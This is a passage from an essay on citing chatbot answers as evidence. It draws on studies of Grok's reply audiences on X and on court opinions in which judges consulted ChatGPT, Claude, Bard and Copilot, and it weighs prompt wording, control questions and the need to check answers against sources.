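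Grok's replies appear far down in threads that most people have already left. In Mei and colleagues' sample, users called on Grok a median of 7.8 hours after the first post, and they had fewer followers than the person who wrote that post.

Migliarini and colleagues report much higher figures, with an average of 38.8 likes for Grok's replies and 54.5 for human replies, not counting the post that started each thread.

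| Sample | Median views | Median likes | Average likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobek and colleagues, March–May 2025 | 44 | 0 | not given |
| Mei and colleagues, August–November 2025 | 20 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Migliarini and colleagues, March–October 2025 | not given | not given | 38.8 |

In Mei and colleagues' sample, the median reply had 20 views but the average was 147, partly because a few very popular replies can raise an average without affecting the median. For example, if 99 replies had 20 views each and the hundredth had 12,720, the average would be 147 but the median would still be 20.

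That can't be the whole explanation, because Mei and colleagues' average was only 0.78 likes, about a fiftieth of 38.8. The two collections must contain different kinds of threads. Mei and colleagues sampled Grok's replies each hour in proportion to its use, so their sample should resemble ordinary use in English. Migliarini and colleagues collected whole threads of at least two turns, which averaged six posts. Their method may have favoured busy threads, which contain more posts and attract more likes. Their averages therefore describe Grok in conversations that people were following, while the medians describe a typical reply.

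The comparison with humans is still informative because Migliarini and colleagues also compared posts within the same thread, where Grok's replies got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than human ones. The researchers suggest that people use Grok as a tool and don't treat it as a peer whose approval matters. But readers may have replied less because they ignored Grok's answers, or because the answers gave them the information they wanted and left nothing to add.

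Each Grok reply usually has a small audience, but the total is large. During Mei and colleagues' study, Grok posted about 8,500 English replies an hour, with an average of 147 views each. That comes to about 30 million views a day, including repeat views by the same person. The average also means that a minority of replies account for most of the views. Someone who cites a reply to sway a crowd will usually fail unless the thread is already popular or somebody spreads the reply further.

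In a dispute between two people, 20 views of Grok's answer may be enough. The opponent is probably one of the viewers, since X normally notifies people of replies. It hardly matters to the two programmers arguing about F# that the rest of X's users never see the answer.

### What the records leave out

The records start when a user tags the bot in public, so they omit any questions the user asked it privately beforehand. Each post on X has a button that opens a private chat with Grok about the post. A user can try several questions there and then ask the most promising one in public. Grok might answer differently the second time, but the user has a better idea of what to expect, and onlookers see only the public question. Users can therefore still select for favorable public replies, though this is harder than selecting a favorable screenshot.

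View counts on X don't include people who see an answer elsewhere. A reply with 20 views can reach many thousands of people as a screenshot on another platform. Researchers normally can't see screenshots shared in a family's WhatsApp group or a company's internal chat. The datasets also leave out pictures of ChatGPT answers posted on X, because the researchers searched for requests to Grok or Perplexity and for those bots' replies. People who cite ChatGPT may do so quite differently from those who cite Grok or Perplexity.

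The counts don't measure whether an answer changed anyone's mind. Wack and Warren state that they did not observe whether it did, and Renault and colleagues' evidence of changed beliefs comes from a survey experiment rather than from X. A researcher could look for opponents who concede after Grok replies, but few people announce that they were wrong. Someone who stops posting may have been convinced, but may also have tired of the argument or logged off.

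## Cases from courts, forums and private quarrels

Judges, unlike people on X, have to explain their decisions in writing. When a judge cites a chatbot in an opinion, readers can usually see what the judge asked and why, and colleagues can reply in the same document. Such opinions show that some judges consult chatbots and how they defend it, but not how common the practice is, because a judge can consult a chatbot without mentioning it. They are also a poor guide to persuasion, since earlier decisions and the trial evidence leave appeal judges little room to change their minds.

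### A trampoline and the word "landscaping"

The insurance test's scenario about a child hurt on an in-ground trampoline came from a real dispute. The homeowner sued the landscaper, James Snell, and his insurer refused to defend him. The policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the word. On appeal in federal court, Newsom (2024) wrote a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result.

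Newsom had started with dictionaries. One definition of landscaping involved changing the plants, and another involved making land look better. Neither fitted his own use of the word, because he had once regraded his yard without improving its looks and considered that landscaping. When he looked at photographs of the trampoline, he felt that it wasn't landscaping, but he couldn't explain why. Half joking, he had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning.

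ChatGPT's definition of landscaping covered changes to outdoor space for "aesthetic or practical purposes". Newsom already thought the same and didn't want to accept the definition for that reason alone, so he asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. He also put both questions to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. ChatGPT's answer to the trampoline question was yes, while Bard's was that it depended on the definition, ending with "There is no right or wrong answer."

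In the main text, Newsom wrote that both models' answers indicated that Snell's work "just might be landscaping". Someone who read only that sentence might think Bard had leaned towards yes, but he added in a footnote that Bard was more equivocal. He printed every question and answer in an appendix, so readers can compare his summary with the originals. He conceded that the second question may have been a mistake. He thinks a chatbot, like a dictionary, is best at showing how people use a word, and less suited to deciding whether the word fits a particular set of facts.

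None of this affected the result in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). The Eleventh Circuit decided the case on Snell's insurance application, in which he had denied doing any work on recreational or playground equipment. Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy, so he lost regardless of what "landscaping" meant.

### Thirty answers about a robbery

A few months later, the same court reviewed the sentence of Joseph Deleon, who had robbed a cashier at gunpoint and left within about a minute. Federal guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" anyone. Rosenbaum (2024), in *United States v. Deleon*, wrote for the court that earlier decisions settled the matter because they counted any threat that left the victim no choice but to comply as physical restraint. In a separate opinion, she argued that those decisions were wrong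 because dictionary definitions of "physically" and "restrained" showed that a restraint has to act on the body.

Newsom agreed with Rosenbaum and also asked chatbots. As far as he knew, no reputable dictionary defines the whole phrase, and he pointed out that a phrase can mean more than its parts. Nobody could work out what "white noise" is from the entries for "white" and "noise". ChatGPT and Claude both gave answers that supported Rosenbaum's reading. When he asked Claude the same question again, he got a slightly different answer, which he admits "rocked me back on my heels".

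Newsom responded by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each. He opened a new chat every time because he had realised that Claude's second answer might have drawn on its first. The thirty answers, all printed in his appendix, varied in length and in their examples, but he found that they agreed at their core that physical restraint requires tangible force, through either bodily contact or a device.

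However, parts of the answers could have helped the prosecution. One of Claude's answers listed blocking someone's path as a form of restraint, and blocking requires no contact. Some courts that read the rule broadly have upheld longer sentences for robbers who blocked a victim's path or the doors of a bank. A prosecutor could have cropped a screenshot of Claude's answer to show only the line about blocking.

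Newsom compares his method to stopping people in the street and asking what the phrase means. They would all word their answers differently, and the ordinary meaning would be whatever the answers had in common. But ten answers from one model show only how that model tends to answer, and in the insurance test GPT-4's answers didn't always match most people's view.

A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, objected more harshly that answers must be opinions if they change when the question is repeated, because facts don't change. This goes too far, because two honestly conducted surveys of the same town will also give slightly different results. The post's better objection is that companies train chatbots on undisclosed text and adjust them using small, unrepresentative groups of people. All thirty answers could therefore share a slant.

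Deleon, like Snell, lost even though the chatbots' answers favoured him. Newsom remains interested in consulting chatbots. Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026) describes a later article in which he and his chief law clerk distinguish what words mean from what ordinary people understand by them. One of their examples is a railway that requires tickets for animals. A snail is an animal, but few people would expect a teacher with a basket of snails to buy tickets for them. Newsom and his clerk think chatbots may help judges learn how people understand such rules.

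### An expert who could not recall the prompt

In *In re Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, the beneficiary complained that the trustee had kept a property in the Bahamas for too long. His expert witness, Mr Ranson, calculated what the trust would have earned from other investments and used Microsoft's Copilot to check the figures. On the stand, Ranson could not remember what he had typed or say which sources Copilot had used.

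The court asked Copilot, on three of its own computers, what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The court acknowledged that the differences were small but held that any variation cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence.

Variation in the answers reassured Newsom and worried the New York court. Both reactions are reasonable, because people define a phrase in many acceptable ways, while an investment has one correct value on a given day. The New York court's three figures differed by only about 0.3%, but even identical figures could have been wrong. The fund's published prices would have shown which, if any, was right.

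The court also asked Copilot whether it was reliable. Copilot answered "You bet", then advised checking with experts on critical issues. The court took this advice as a sign that Copilot's developers recognise the need for human supervision. They may, but the advice doesn't help much in judging Ranson's figures, since a chatbot can attach it to correct and incorrect calculations alike.

The court had already rejected Ranson's evidence on other grounds, including that he had used the wrong period and left out taxes and fees. But the judge also set a rule for future cases. Lawyers must disclose that AI generated a piece of evidence before they introduce it, and the court should first hold a hearing on whether experts in the field generally accept the method.

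### A dog in a hot car

Niya Ross left her dog Cinnamon in a parked car in Washington, with the windows open a few inches, on a day when the temperature reached 98°F (37°C). She was gone for about an hour and twenty minutes, and firefighters released the dog before she returned. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty, although nobody had measured the temperature inside the car and an animal control officer testified that Cinnamon "looked fine". On appeal, prosecutors argued that everyone knows a dog would suffer in such conditions.

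The judges in *Ross v. United States* (Shanker, Howard and Deahl, 2025) split two to one. Shanker, joined by Howard, reversed the conviction because common knowledge could not replace missing evidence. Deahl cited ChatGPT in his dissent, and Shanker replied in a footnote with a ChatGPT answer of his own. The table lists the questions they asked ChatGPT.

| Judge | Question, in short | ChatGPT's answer |
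|---|---|---|
| Deahl | Is it harmful to leave a dog in a car for 80 minutes at 98°F with the windows slightly open? | Yes, "very harmful" |
| Deahl | Is it harmful to leave a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F (−4°C)? | It depends on coat, health, shelter and other factors |
| Shanker | What was a clean, working 2002 Dodge Intrepid without significant dents worth in 2012? | Probably $3,000 to $5,000 |
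| Deahl | Was a working 2002 Intrepid worth over $1,000 in 2012, beyond a reasonable doubt? | Probably, but certainty depends on condition, mileage and other factors |
| Deahl | Was harm to a dog in such a car likely, beyond a reasonable doubt? | "Yes, beyond a reasonable doubt" |

The German shepherd came from an earlier case in which the court had overturned a conviction, and Deahl used it as a control. If ChatGPT called every hardship harmful, its answer about Cinnamon would mean little, but it hedged about the shepherd, much as the court had. He also had his three law clerks ask the first question, and each got an answer that began with a clear "Yes".

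Shanker's question about the Dodge was also a control, but it gave the opposite result. In another earlier case, the court had held that the evidence did not prove such a car was worth more than $1,000. ChatGPT's lowest estimate was three times that, so a confident answer from ChatGPT doesn't mean a court would consider the point proved.

Deahl then reworded Shanker's question to include the legal standard of proof, and ChatGPT became more cautious. He took this as confirmation that its answers matched the court's decisions. But he had also changed the car from one that was "pretty clean", with no significant dents or scratches, to one that was merely "operable". ChatGPT gave the car's condition as one reason for caution, so nobody can tell which change produced the new answer.

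His question about the dog also didn't mention sun or shade, though the judges disagreed about whether a tree had shaded the car. Shanker thought the video seemed to show the car in the shade, while Deahl saw only "a light smattering" of shade on a car that faced the sun. Anyone who thought the shade mattered would have wanted to include it in the question to ChatGPT.

Deahl claimed less for ChatGPT than a quotation from his dissent might suggest. He wrote that it is "definitely not" a good guide to common knowledge, because it can also supply facts that few people know, such as that element 41 is niobium. He argued that learning a claim is true is only weak evidence that it is common knowledge, while learning it is false is strong evidence that it isn't. Shanker shared the doubts about ChatGPT as a guide. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, describes Shanker as "explicitly rejecting"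 it, which overstates the footnote.

Howard wrote separately about the use of AI in courts. His main worry was confidentiality, since a judge who pastes a draft into a chatbot could reveal a decision before the court announces it. He praised both colleagues for using ChatGPT to think through the problem while making the decision themselves.

ChatGPT's answer about the dog supported the conviction, which the court overturned. In all three cases where judges asked chatbots about the point in dispute, the answers favoured the side that lost. This hardly proves that chatbots don't persuade judges, since an application form decided Snell's case and precedent decided Deleon's. But *Ross* does show that a judge can read a colleague's ChatGPT answer and still vote the other way.

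### Who writes the question

A judge who consults a chatbot in private gives neither side a chance to object to the wording of the question. Ross's lawyer, for example, might have wanted Deahl's question to mention the tree. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) argues that consulting a chatbot this way may count as an improper ex parte communication, meaning contact with a judge about a case while one or both sides are absent. Judges also consult dictionaries in private, but a dictionary's entry for "landscaping" doesn't depend on how the judge describes the trampoline.

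Newsom accepts that prompt shopping is a risk, but replies that judges already choose among dictionary definitions and seldom explain their choice. He thinks a chatbot is probably harder to manipulate than a dictionary if the judge discloses the whole process. His appendices are a good model of such disclosure, although readers still have to trust that the judge has left nothing out. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026), by contrast, concludes that language models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers".

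A colleague can at least reply to a chatbot answer that is cited openly, but it is harder to respond to a suspicion of hidden use. In February 2026, Edith Jones, a judge on another federal appeals court, questioned in a footnote in an election case whether the trial judge, Xavier Rodriguez, had used AI improperly. In *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*, Zeller objects that the article Jones cited did not support the suggestion.

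In private quarrels, too, one side writes the question. Suppose one partner asks a chatbot whether it is rude to arrive two hours late for dinner without calling, but doesn't mention that the other partner's phone had died. The answer may be sensible but no help in judging what happened that evening. Sending a screenshot of it invites the other partner to ask again and mention the phone. The couple would do better to agree first on what happened, which might make the chatbot unnecessary.

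Forum users can ask control questions, as the judges did. In the F# compiler dispute, the opponent could take code that everyone in the thread knows the compiler accepts and ask the same chatbot, in the citer's wording, whether the compiler will reject it. A wrong answer would give onlookers a specific reason to discount the citer's screenshot. This test is more informative than an opposing screenshot because onlookers already know the right answer. One control can mislead, as the Dodge and the German shepherd show, so the opponent should try several and post them all.

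### "But ChatGPT said…"

Stop Citing AI, a web page meant as a reply to people who cite chatbots, argues that language models only predict likely words, so their answers may sound convincing without being accurate. It compares a chatbot to someone who has read thousands of books but can't remember which book said what. The page says the answers can be right and even insightful, and asks only that people stop pasting them "as if that's authoritative".

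The comparison with a forgetful reader is the best part of the argument. If people can't say where they learned something, others can't check the source, and Ranson's evidence had this fault. The page is less convincing when it describes an answer as "a common combination of words, not a fact", because a sentence like "Paris is the capital of France" is both.

The page also doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong. Replying to the F# screenshot with a link to the page gives onlookers a reason to trust the screenshot less, but no reason to prefer C#. The person who posted the screenshot may fairly ask what is wrong with its argument.

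A stronger reply to the campaign is that people who don't cite a chatbot often cite nothing at all, and an answer that someone has checked against its sources can be better evidence than an unaided opinion. Newsom had two unsatisfactory dictionary definitions and a hunch from some photographs before he asked ChatGPT, which gave him a definition he could compare with the dictionaries and print for others to criticise. A programmer who uses a chatbot to find the right page of the F# documentation, reads it and links to it also contributes more to the thread than someone who writes "in my experience, C# is better".

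This reply is a better argument for checking chatbot answers than for relying on them. Once the programmer has linked to the documentation, onlookers can ignore the chatbot's answer and read the page. The chatbot was still of some use in finding it, especially if nobody else in the thread would have known where to look.

Chatbot answers need checking even when the chatbot seems to know the subject. Ronald Sandgrund, who wrote the article in Colorado Lawyer, spent nearly three years asking chatbots about Wilderness Frisbee, an obscure game with, he believes, only one published description. No two of the dozens of answers matched, and they became less accurate until the game was almost unrecognisable. In June 2026, the three leading models gave accurate and consistent answers. Sandgrund could recognise the errors and the improvement because he knew the game. An onlooker shown one of the earlier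 answers would have had to find the published description to check it.

Human-written sources need checking too. In *Ross*, Shanker cited a US Department of Energy web page for the claim that air under trees can be up to 25°F cooler than air above nearby blacktop. He subtracted 25 from 98 and suggested that the inside of Ross's car could have been at 73°F. But the page is about outdoor air, and a parked car traps heat. Shanker did not vouch for the figure and used it only to show how common sense might go wrong. Because he cited the page, readers can check what it covers.
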